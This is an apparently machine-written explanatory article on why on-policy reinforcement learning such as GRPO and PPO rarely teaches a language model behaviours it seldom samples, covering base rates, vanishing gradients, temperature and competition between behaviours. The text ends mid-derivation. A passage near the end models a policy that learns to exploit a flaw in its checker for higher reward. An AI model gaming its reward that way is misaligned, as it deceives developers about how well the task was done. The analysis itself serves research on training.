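# Why on-policy reinforcement learning struggles to teach a language model behaviour it rarely produces

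## How a language model is trained on its own outputs

Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and error, making better-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it on language models that can already write, mostly to improve their mathematics, their programming and the way they respond to requests. In the on-policy version, the model trains on its own outputs. It writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and an update adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to write a good answer in advance, but the scorer can only score what the model writes, and the model almost never produces some of the behaviours that developers want.

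### The model as a policy

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output $y$ given a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

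where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens written so far. Reinforcement learning has its own word for such an object. A policy, as Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is a model that maps states to actions. For a language model, Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, takes the state to be the prompt plus everything written up to that point, and the action to be the next token. The product form matters for rare behaviours: one improbable token near the start makes every output that passes through it improbable too.

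A training run begins from a starting model, which can be either a base model or an instruction-tuned model. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it is given. If the prompt is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as an exam paper would. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, so it responds to the prompt rather than continuing it.

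The two are less distinct than their names suggest. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, so the researchers suspected that their pretraining data contained question-and-answer pairs. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate when given only the question, but answered more often when a template presented the exchange as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

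### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the settings of a large run that started directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step uses 32 questions. For each question, the current model writes 16 complete outputs, called rollouts, sampled from its unmodified probabilities, which makes 512 rollouts per step. The 16 rollouts for one question form a group.

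A program then scores every rollout. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs test cases. A second, equally weighted part of the reward goes to rollouts that keep their reasoning inside designated tags. Training against such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program only has to return a number, not a description of a better answer, and, as Jaeger and Geiger stress, it need not be differentiable.

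The raw reward says how well a rollout did, but an update needs to know whether it did better or worse than usual. The advantage supplies this: the reward minus a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method that DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the group itself. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

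$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The last operation changes the weights. In its simplest form the update follows the policy gradient,

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after pretraining, Lambert explains the policy gradient as a product of two factors. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to move the weights to make an output more likely. The advantage sets how far to move, and its sign determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The expectation is over outputs that the model itself produces, and in practice it is an average over the rollouts in the batch. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so training reinforces the clumsy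 opening of a correct solution along with the rest.

In practice, training is only approximately on-policy. DeepSeek's system generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, with one update for each, so the model had already been updated several times before it trained on the later batches. GRPO corrects for this gap by weighting each term in the formula by the ratio of new to old probability, and it clips that ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

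Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Take a group of 16 rollouts in which one earns 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.0625, so without the division the successful rollout has an advantage of about 0.94 and each failure about −0.06. The standard deviation is about 0.24, and dividing by it gives 3.87 and −0.26. In a group with equal numbers of successes and failures, the division turns advantages of ±0.5 into ±1. The division therefore gives a lone success much more weight relative to successes on easier questions. Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out. Lambert replies that the questions that lose weight without the division may be the hard ones from which the model has most to learn. With rewards of 0 and 1, dropping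 the division scales the advantages down, not up as Lambert says, because the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat the methods as different ways of handling the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero.

### Imitation and the KL penalty

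Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the same model on outputs written by a person or another model. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one formula, which multiplies the gradient of a log-probability by a coefficient. GRPO uses text from the model and a coefficient derived from the advantage, while SFT uses text from a dataset and a coefficient that is always 1.

SFT can raise the probability of any text that a developer puts into the dataset, however unlikely the model was to produce it beforehand. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 13.8 for one in a million, so an unlikely token gets a stronger push than a likely one. On-policy reinforcement learning trains only on text that the model produces. Nie observes that if the model never enters a certain kind of prefix, the reward does not directly force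 that prefix into the policy. Developers often run a short stage of SFT, known as a cold start, before reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can train a model to imitate any text, but it can also damage abilities the model already has. Nie showed this with a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, trained on grade-school mathematics problems. Mild SFT raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2%, and a light reinforcement learning run raised it to 47.2%, both with little damage to other abilities. A deliberately harsh SFT run lowered accuracy to 42.0% and also cut the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 43.6% to 36.4%. The experiment used only one small model and a minimal reinforcement learning set-up, so it cannot rank the two methods.

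Many reinforcement learning runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually a fixed copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the model's own outputs, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It grows when the model favours outputs to which the reference assigns low probability. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Recent runs often omit the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that it was mainly needed because reward models, which are learned scorers, become unreliable on unfamiliar text, and that a rule-based checker does not have this weakness.

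It would be natural to blame the penalty for keeping rare behaviours rare, and the mathematics gives only limited support for that. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives the policy that best satisfies reward and penalty together:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the weights on the right are rescaled until they sum to one. An output with probability zero under the reference stays at zero. But with a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.04$, the exponential multiplies a successful output's weight by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Even a one-in-a-million behaviour would dominate at that optimum. The formula describes where training would end if it found the optimum. It does not say that a run with a finite number of rollouts will get there.

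### Two behaviours a model seldom shows

Suppose a developer wants a base model to return data that other software can read, and prompts it for the University of Bologna's name and founding year in JSON, a text format in which braces enclose pairs of field names and values. The correct output is `{"name": "University of Bologna", "founded": 1088}`. The base model instead writes a sentence saying that the university was founded in 1088 and is the oldest in Europe. The information is right, but the checker can't parse the sentence as JSON, so the reward is 0. If the model has a one in ten thousand chance of producing an opening brace as its first token, then on average at most one output in ten thousand can be correct, however well the model knows the rest of the format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises against using reinforcement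 learning where a model only has to adopt a format, because imitation is faster, cheaper and more stable.

The other case is a question that can't be answered from the information given. Marta buys some notebooks at 2 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get? The number of notebooks is missing, but the model assumes four and replies "12 euros". A better response would be to say that there isn't enough information, or simply "I don't know". Declining to answer in this way is called abstention.

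The reward itself can discourage abstention. A checker that only compares final answers with known ones gives an abstention 0, the same as a wrong guess, while a guess on an answerable question is sometimes right and earns a reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that models refused unanswerable questions less often after reinforcement learning, and attributes this to rewards that fail to discourage overconfident answers. A developer who wants a model to abstain has to reward abstention as well as get the model to produce it.

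### The base rate

In both cases, the quantity of interest is the base rate $p$, the probability that the starting model shows the behaviour on a given kind of prompt. Formally, $p$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all outputs $y$ that show the behaviour, where $\theta$ is the model's weights at the start of training. It depends on both the model and the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that, with the same weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of a standard set of mathematics problems when given the bare question and 0.0% under the template written for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These figures are not base rates, because Liu and colleagues scored the model's most probable continuation instead of random samples.

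A related measure counts success over several tries. For one problem with success probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent outputs is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this chance over a set of problems. At $p = 0.01$, a single try succeeds once in a hundred times and a hundred tries succeed about 63% of the time, so a large $k$ brings out abilities that one try would miss. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns against putting the observed success rate straight into the formula, which on average underestimates pass@k. The better estimate generates $n \geq k$ outputs, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes

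$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in ten outputs, this gives 0.50 for pass@5, while the simple formula gives 0.41. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k to compare what models can potentially solve before and after training. When training uses groups of 16 outputs, pass@16 is the expected share of groups with at least one success.

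Whether a base rate is too small depends on the number of rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs, or about 5.3 million outputs. If every prompt in such a run called for the behaviour, and $p$ stayed at its starting value, a behaviour with a base rate of one in a billion would have about a half percent chance of appearing at all, so in practice it never occurs. At one in a hundred thousand, it would appear about 53 times across some 330,000 groups of 16 rollouts, and even at one in a hundred, only 15% of groups would contain it. At these rates the behaviour occurs, but rarely. Most groups have no examples of it, and the model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward. At one in five, 97% of groups would contain the behaviour, which is often enough for nearly every question to allow a comparison between rollouts with and without it.

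A small test can make a rare behaviour seem absent. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% or so, and at that rate a run of DeepSeek's size would contain about 16,000 instances. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a model that solves 10% of its problems, which reinforcement learning might raise to 80%, with one that solves 0% and makes no progress. The difficult cases lie between 0% and 10%. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this range in small models that play text puzzles. At one level of rarity, no run learned the wanted move with the normal number of rollouts, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as many.

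Many practitioners believe that on-policy reinforcement learning makes a behaviour common only if the behaviour already appears and earns reward often enough in the model's own rollouts. On this view, a model won't learn a behaviour with a base rate near zero until something other than the reward makes it appear.

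## What one update does to a behaviour that was not sampled

The claim that a model learns only what appears in its own rollouts is based on how a single update is calculated. Suppose the model writes 16 rollouts for the Bologna prompt, all of them prose sentences. Some give the right founding year and some a wrong one, but the checker gives them all 0 because none is valid JSON.

### A group with equal rewards

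Every reward in the group equals the mean of 0, so the standard deviation is also 0 and GRPO's formula for the advantage becomes 0/0. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. Each rollout's contribution to the update is scaled by its advantage, so this group changes nothing. The rollouts with the right year get no credit for it, because they earned the same reward as the others. The same happens whenever all the rewards in a group are equal. If all 16 rollouts were valid JSON and earned 1, their advantages would also be zero.

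*ExTra* (2026) proves this for GRPO's clipped objective. Every term in that objective is a multiple of the advantage, which is zero here, so the reward part has no gradient. A KL penalty still pulls the model towards its reference, but if the reference is the starting model, this can't raise the behaviour above its base rate. Other groups in the same batch can also change the weights.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a conversation between several people and decide, at each point, whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice at about 13% of the points. GRPO barely changed the model's macro-F1, a score that weights both decisions equally. It was 0.536 before training and 0.520 or 0.549 afterwards, depending on the reward, and these differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. They attribute the failure to prompts on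 which every rollout made the same wrong decision. A further experiment supplied, by their estimate, five to ten times as much effective gradient, but performance still didn't improve.

### How often a group contains the behaviour

All $G$ rollouts in a group miss a behaviour of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^G$, so, as with pass@k, the chance that the group contains it at least once is

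$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

For $p = 1/1000$ and $G = 16$, this is $1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016$, so about one group in 63 contains the behaviour. With 32 groups per step, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, one such group would appear about every two steps if every prompt called for the behaviour.

A group also needs at least one failure to compare with the success, so the exact chance of a useful group is $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$. For a rare behaviour, $p^G$ is negligible. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this formula to choose which problems to train on. With 8 rollouts per group, at least 83.2% of groups are useful when the success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, but only 57% are at a success rate of 0.1.

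One remedy is to use larger groups, which are more likely to contain a success. *sGPO* (2026) proposes about $1/p$ rollouts per group, which gives one success on average. At $p = 1/1000$, that means 1,000 rollouts for one prompt, and 37% of such groups would still contain no success. Larger groups also don't make the behaviour more frequent. The developer can expect 16 successes on average from 16,000 rollouts, whether they are divided into 1,000 groups of 16 or 16 groups of 1,000.

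### What a lone success does

At $p = 1/1000$, more than 99% of the groups of 16 that contain the behaviour contain it exactly once. As in the earlier example, the lone success then has an advantage of about 0.94, or 3.87 after division by the standard deviation. In general, if $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed and the rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

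The rarer outcome in a group always gets the larger weight, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) also describes. A behaviour the model seldom shows can therefore strongly affect the model's parameters when it does appear.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) shows that for a group with $c$ correct and $m$ incorrect rollouts, the squared length of GRPO's update from the whole group is $cm/(c+m)^2$ times the squared distance between the mean gradient direction of the correct rollouts and that of the incorrect ones. The factor is 0.25 for eight successes and eight failures, and 0.059 for one success and 15 failures. If the distance is the same, the group with one success moves the model about half as far as the balanced group.

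The direction of that update is also less reliable. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that the average over successes comes from very few rollouts, often just one. If the only JSON output in the group puts each field on its own line, the update reinforces the line breaks as strongly as the braces.

Dividing by the standard deviation only partly compensates for a behaviour's rarity. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that the division multiplies a prompt's expected gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 32 at $p = 1/1000$. That figure assumes an exact standard deviation. In a group of $G = 16$ samples that includes rewards of both 0 and 1, the measured standard deviation can't be smaller than 0.24, so the actual boost at $p = 1/1000$ is only about 3.9. Once $p$ is well below $1/G$, the average update still shrinks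 in proportion to $p$. Other objectives give rare successes more weight, but they also require a success to be sampled.

### The expected gradient

Sampling is only part of the difficulty, because the gradient itself is small even when one can calculate it exactly. Consider a model that chooses among a fixed list of behaviours. Each behaviour $i$ has a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

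$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With rewards $r_i$, the mean reward is $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$. Raising the logit $z_k$ increases $p_k$ and reduces every other probability:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_k} = p_k(1-p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_k} = -p_i\,p_k \quad (i \neq k).$$

Multiplying each of these by its reward and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = p_k r_k - p_k \sum_i p_i r_i = p_k\,(r_k - J).$$

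The factor $r_k - J$ is the behaviour's advantage over the average, and $p_k$ is how often the model produces it. If the behaviour earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then $J = p_k$ and the gradient on the behaviour's logit is $p_k(1-p_k)$. This is 0.25 at $p_k = 1/2$ but only about 0.001 at $p_k = 1/1000$, even though the advantage has risen from 0.5 to 0.999. SFT on an example of the behaviour follows the gradient of $\log p_k$ instead, which is $1-p_k$, or 0.999 at $p_k = 1/1000$, a thousand times larger.

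The same formula applies to each token of a longer output, multiplied by the probability that the model reaches that point in the text. Suppose the model opens with a brace once in ten thousand outputs, but completes the JSON correctly whenever it does. The logit of the opening brace gets a gradient of about 0.0001. The logits of later tokens can't get a larger one, because the model reaches those tokens only after writing the brace.

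The expected gradient averages very unequal updates. According to *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026), if a rewarded output has probability $q$, one occurrence in a batch of $N$ samples contributes $1/(Nq)$ times the output's average contribution per batch. With $N = 16$ and $q = 1/1000$, that factor is 62.5, and most batches contribute nothing towards the output.

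*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of training an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. One run used supervised training on the correct labels. The other used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The supervised run improved steadily, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of samples per image.

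### The theorem of Razin and colleagues

For language models, the idea that training stalls when rewards hardly vary goes back to Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They proved that for a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x;\theta)$ and rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\text{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}.$$

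Here $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. The mean reward doesn't appear in the expression, so if nearly all the model's outputs earn about the same reward, the expected gradient is near zero whether that reward is low or high.

The proof splits the outputs by whether their reward is within $c$ of the mean. Outputs outside that range can have a large effect on the gradient, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\text{STD}^2/c^2$. Outputs inside it have almost equal rewards, so the softmax makes their effects nearly cancel, leaving at most a multiple of $c$. Setting $c = \text{STD}^{2/3}$ limits both contributions to a multiple of $\text{STD}^{2/3}$, which is small when the standard deviation is small.

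The bound is loose for a single rare behaviour. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the bound shrinks roughly as $p^{1/3}$, while the gradient on the behaviour's logit shrinks as $p$. The theorem is useful because it covers any bounded reward and any model that ends in a softmax.

The gradient also vanishes under the same conditions in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO derives. PPO replaces the expected reward with a clipped objective. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient of this objective differs from that of the expected reward by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the current policy and the policy that produced the samples. That distance is zero at the start of each PPO iteration and usually stays small, so the two gradients usually stay close. Optimizers such as Adam don't solve the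 problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, and the affected prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest.

To see how often this happens, Razin and colleagues ran PPO on seven text-generation datasets with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a low mean reward and almost no variation in reward. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage; the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering. On that dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for SFT. PPO tended to change rewards more on prompts where they already varied, a pattern almost absent with SFT.

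Poor exploration could also explain that result, so Razin and colleagues removed it as a factor by using classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded one label for each example. For some examples, that label was not among those used in the first stage. SFT learned these new labels quickly, but reinforcement learning failed to learn them in a reasonable time even with the exact gradient, so unlimited sampling would not have been enough.

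A further proof compares training times for a simple linear classifier. The time reinforcement learning needs to make the correct label the most probable grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}^2$, while the time SFT needs grows no faster than $\ln(1/\text{STD})$. With rewards of 1 and −1, $\text{STD}^2$ equals $4p(1-p)$, which is about $4p$ when $p$ is small. A label that starts a hundred times rarer therefore takes about a hundred times longer to learn with reinforcement learning, but only a fixed amount longer with SFT.

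Later work reaches similar conclusions for GRPO. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) bounds the gradient by the standard deviation of rewards within the sampled group, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the signal is strongest when the model succeeds half the time. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, because training automatically concentrates on problems the model solves only some of the time.

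*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists some of the training methods meant to avoid spending compute on groups with equal rewards: DAPO draws new samples to replace the groups it discards, GRESO predicts which prompts will produce such groups and skips them, and RL-ZVP builds non-zero advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. The first two help when some prompts give mixed rewards and others don't. If a behaviour is rare on every prompt, skipping prompts saves compute but doesn't produce any successes.

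### How an unsampled behaviour can still change

A softmax gives every output some probability, so on-policy training can in principle sample any behaviour, unless the sampler cuts off the least likely tokens. With unlimited samples, training would eventually sample and reinforce every rewarded behaviour. In practice, a run has a finite number of rollouts, and a behaviour that doesn't appear in them gets no direct reinforcement, though its probability can still change indirectly.

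One of these is a penalty on a different output. When an update lowers the probability of a sampled output, the lost probability has to go to other outputs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the update raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already have. Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" 90% of the time, with "Founded" 9.99% of the time and with a brace 0.01% of the time. A penalty on "The", with a step size of 1, changes these figures to about 88.1%, 11.9% and 0.0108%. "Founded" gains nearly two percentage points, while the brace gains less than 0.001 of a point.

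The brace can also lose probability. If the model samples "Founded" and the update penalises it instead, most of the freed probability goes to "The", which rises to about 98%. The brace falls to 0.0044%, less than half its previous value.

Whether a group of failures produces any penalty depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the group mean, failures that all earn the same reward have zero advantage and produce no penalty. A fixed baseline above the failure reward penalises them all. With a baseline of 0.5, for example, all 16 prose answers have an advantage of −0.5, and the update pushes the model away from each of them. *CoRPO* (2025) does something similar by setting a minimum for GRPO's baseline, so that incorrect outputs never get a positive advantage. But a uniform penalty doesn't show which outputs would be better. If every possible output earned the same reward, the expected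 gradient $p_k(r_k - J)$ would be zero, so the pushes would cancel on average.

Penalties can still work when a good alternative is already fairly likely. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems using only their incorrect answers, giving each answer a reward of −1 without subtracting a group mean. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B scored 94.0% on the MATH test set after this training, compared with 93.9% after GRPO. Without this training but with its reasoning mode on, the model scored 94.5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalties refined what the model already knew rather than introducing entirely new behaviour.

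A penalty can also make a model explore more. *e3* (2025) proves that when a model samples its most likely action and that action is wrong, penalising it spreads the probability more evenly over the alternatives. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and a stop action, GRPO's penalties on failed attempts made stopping less likely. The average attempt grew from 15 actions to 45, the model came across the right action, and the reward then rose quickly. Without the penalties, the reward did not improve. The right answer here was one action out of 100, which is much easier to find by chance than a long piece of text.

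Rewards for other behaviour can push a rare one down. Suppose half of a model's rollouts are correct, but only one in a thousand reaches the answer by a particular rare method. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the chance that a group produces an update without containing the rare method:

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall success rate, $\tau$ the probability of the rare method and $N$ the group size. With $\mu = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.001$ and $N = 16$, this comes to 98.4%. In a simplified model of such an update, when the sampled rewards are positive on balance, the logits of all unsampled outputs fall, again in proportion to their probabilities. The rare method can therefore lose probability even though it is correct. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analyse the same simplified model and find that the effect of unsampled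 outputs fades as the number of rollouts per prompt grows.

All these calculations assume that each logit can change independently. In a real model, the same weights produce the logits for every prompt and position. If the model is rewarded for writing valid JSON in answer to a question about Paris, the update may also raise the probability of a brace for the Bologna question, even though no Bologna rollout contained one. Razin and colleagues' proof about training time assumes inputs so different that training on one has no effect on another, which rules out this effect. Its estimate for reinforcement learning may therefore be too pessimistic when prompts are similar.

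### Temperature and entropy bonuses

Developers can try to raise $p$ by making the sampling more random. The usual method is to divide all logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax, which changes each probability $p_i$ to a value proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. A temperature above 1 makes likely tokens less likely and unlikely tokens more likely, whether or not the unlikely tokens are useful.

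Suppose a model begins with a brace 0.01% of the time and with a prose opening 99.94% of the time, and 50,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.05% equally. After the brace, it needs 15 more tokens to complete the JSON. At each step, the right token has a probability of 99.95%, and 50,000 wrong tokens share the rest. The table shows what happens as the temperature rises.

| Temperature | Opening brace | Right token at each later step | Complete JSON output |
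|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99.95% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.046% | 98.9% | about 1 in 2,600 |
| 2 | 0.17% | 16.7% | about 1 in 300 trillion |

Raising the temperature slightly makes the complete output nearly four times as likely. At a temperature of 2, the brace is 17 times as likely as at the start, but the model almost never gets through the next 15 tokens without a mistake. A higher temperature helps the model make one unlikely choice but makes mistakes more likely at every step where it was already right, so the best temperature depends on which steps are difficult.

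An entropy bonus changes the training objective instead of the sampling. It adds a multiple of the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, to the reward. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many options. The gradient of $H$ with respect to the logit of token $k$ is $-p_k(\log p_k + H)$, which is positive for rare tokens. Unlike the gradient of the reward term, it doesn't disappear when all the rewards in a group are equal. But the factor $p_k$ makes it small for very rare tokens, and it doesn't depend on which tokens would lead to a reward. In the example, the bonus's gradients on the 50,000 irrelevant opening tokens add up to about ten times its gradient on the brace.

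Razin and colleagues tested both remedies on NarrativeQA. With default settings, PPO reached a training reward of 0.101. Temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 lowered it to 0.077, 0.060 and 0.044, and entropy bonuses of increasing strength lowered it to 0.080, 0.024 and 0.011. Higher learning rates did no better. These results are for one small model, T5-base, and the lowest raised temperature was well above a mild setting such as 1.2. An SFT stage before PPO raised the reward to 0.537. An SFT stage with 40% of the training steps and 1% of the labelled examples achieved 96% of that reward.

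## How a rare behaviour spreads or dies out over a training run

A single update barely changes the probability of a behaviour that the model rarely samples, but each update also affects what the model samples next. A behaviour that gets above-average reward becomes a little more likely, so it appears in more rollouts and the next update reinforces it more strongly. A behaviour that doesn't appear isn't reinforced, and it tends to lose probability to other behaviours that are rewarded. Over hundreds of steps, this feedback can make a rare behaviour nearly universal or eliminate it.

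### Feedback between sampling and reward

The simplest case has two behaviours, one earning 1 and the other 0, and a single adjustable number, the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ of the rewarded one. If training follows the exact expected gradient in very small steps, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. While $p$ is small it grows at a rate of about $p^2$, so a behaviour that is half as common grows four times more slowly. Going from 1/1000 to 1/2 takes about 1,013 units of $t$. The first doubling, from 0.1% to 0.2%, uses up about 501 of them, and the climb from 10% to 50% only 13. On a chart, the success rate of such a run looks flat for most of its length and then shoots up. This is the take-off, and it needs no change in the learning rule.

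*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of the same kind, borrowed from population genetics, to forecast how behaviours change during reinforcement learning. In each batch, a behaviour present in a fraction $f$ of rollouts, with mean advantage $\bar{A}$, gains log-weight in proportion to $f \cdot \bar{A}$. The report compares predicted with realised reward gains across 318 post-training runs. How common a behaviour was after supervised fine-tuning partly predicted the result, but adding the behaviour's advantage made the forecasts more accurate.

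Most prompts allow more than one rewarded behaviour, and these compete. Geodesic, a research group, illustrates the competition with a toy model of three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. For the two best actions, $a$ and $b$, the gradient formula for a softmax gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (p_a - p_b)(r^{*} - J),$$

where $r^{*}$ is their shared reward and $J$ the average reward. The last factor stays positive as long as the model sometimes chooses the worse action, so whichever of the two starts ahead keeps extending its lead. Suppose the checker for the Bologna prompt accepts JSON on one line and JSON spread over several lines, and the model begins with 2% of the first and 1% of the second. Training will widen that gap even though the two forms earn exactly the same.

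When the two actions start equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equally likely, but training on sampled actions doesn't. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with the same symmetric start came to favour different actions, depending on which one they happened to sample in the first few steps. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread between runs.

Training can also reinforce a common behaviour faster than a rare one that earns more reward. Suppose a model fails at a task 94.9% of the time, solves it in an ordinary way 5% of the time for an average reward of 0.8, and exploits a flaw in the checker 0.1% of the time for a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.041. The logit of the ordinary solution then grows about 40 times as fast as that of the exploit, because the model samples the ordinary solution 50 times as often. Geodesic simulated competition between two behaviours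 with these rewards and found that a model that rarely used the exploit learned the ordinary solution first, and moved to the exploit only with much more training. In this toy model, following the exact gradient always leads to the highest-reward action eventually, but a real run may stop long before that.

Geodesic warns that none of this proves that language models behave the same way. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), which Geodesic credits with the first proof of the widening lead, provides some evidence. Its experiments start from language models fine-tuned to mix two policies, called Alice and Bob in one version. Reinforcement learning on one set of questions drove Bob's probability to 1 and Alice's to 0. Accuracy on a second set fell to 0%, even though both sets contained the same underlying questions. The model had stopped selecting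 one of its policies rather than lost the ability to answer. Because the researchers built these mixtures on purpose, the experiments show that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

### Slow escape from a near-certain wrong answer

Competition harms learning most when the model already strongly favours an answer that is good but not the best. Suppose the scorer for the Bologna prompt gives 1 for JSON, 0.9 for a correct sentence and 0.1 for a wrong sentence, and the model produces these 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses the same rewards and probabilities for three abstract actions. The ordinary policy gradient took more than 7,000 iterations to escape to the best action, even though it was computed exactly, without sampling noise.

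The delay begins with the first updates. The average reward is 0.149, so the logit of the correct sentence grows about 4.4 times as fast as that of JSON, and the model becomes increasingly likely to write sentences. When it writes them almost every time, the few wrong ones pull the average reward below 0.9, which gives the correct sentence a positive advantage. Because the model almost always writes the correct sentence, that sentence's logit grows at almost the full rate, while the logit of JSON changes at a rate scaled down by JSON's tiny probability.

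Mei and Osband give the condition for progress close to this point, with actions 1, 2 and 3 in order of reward:

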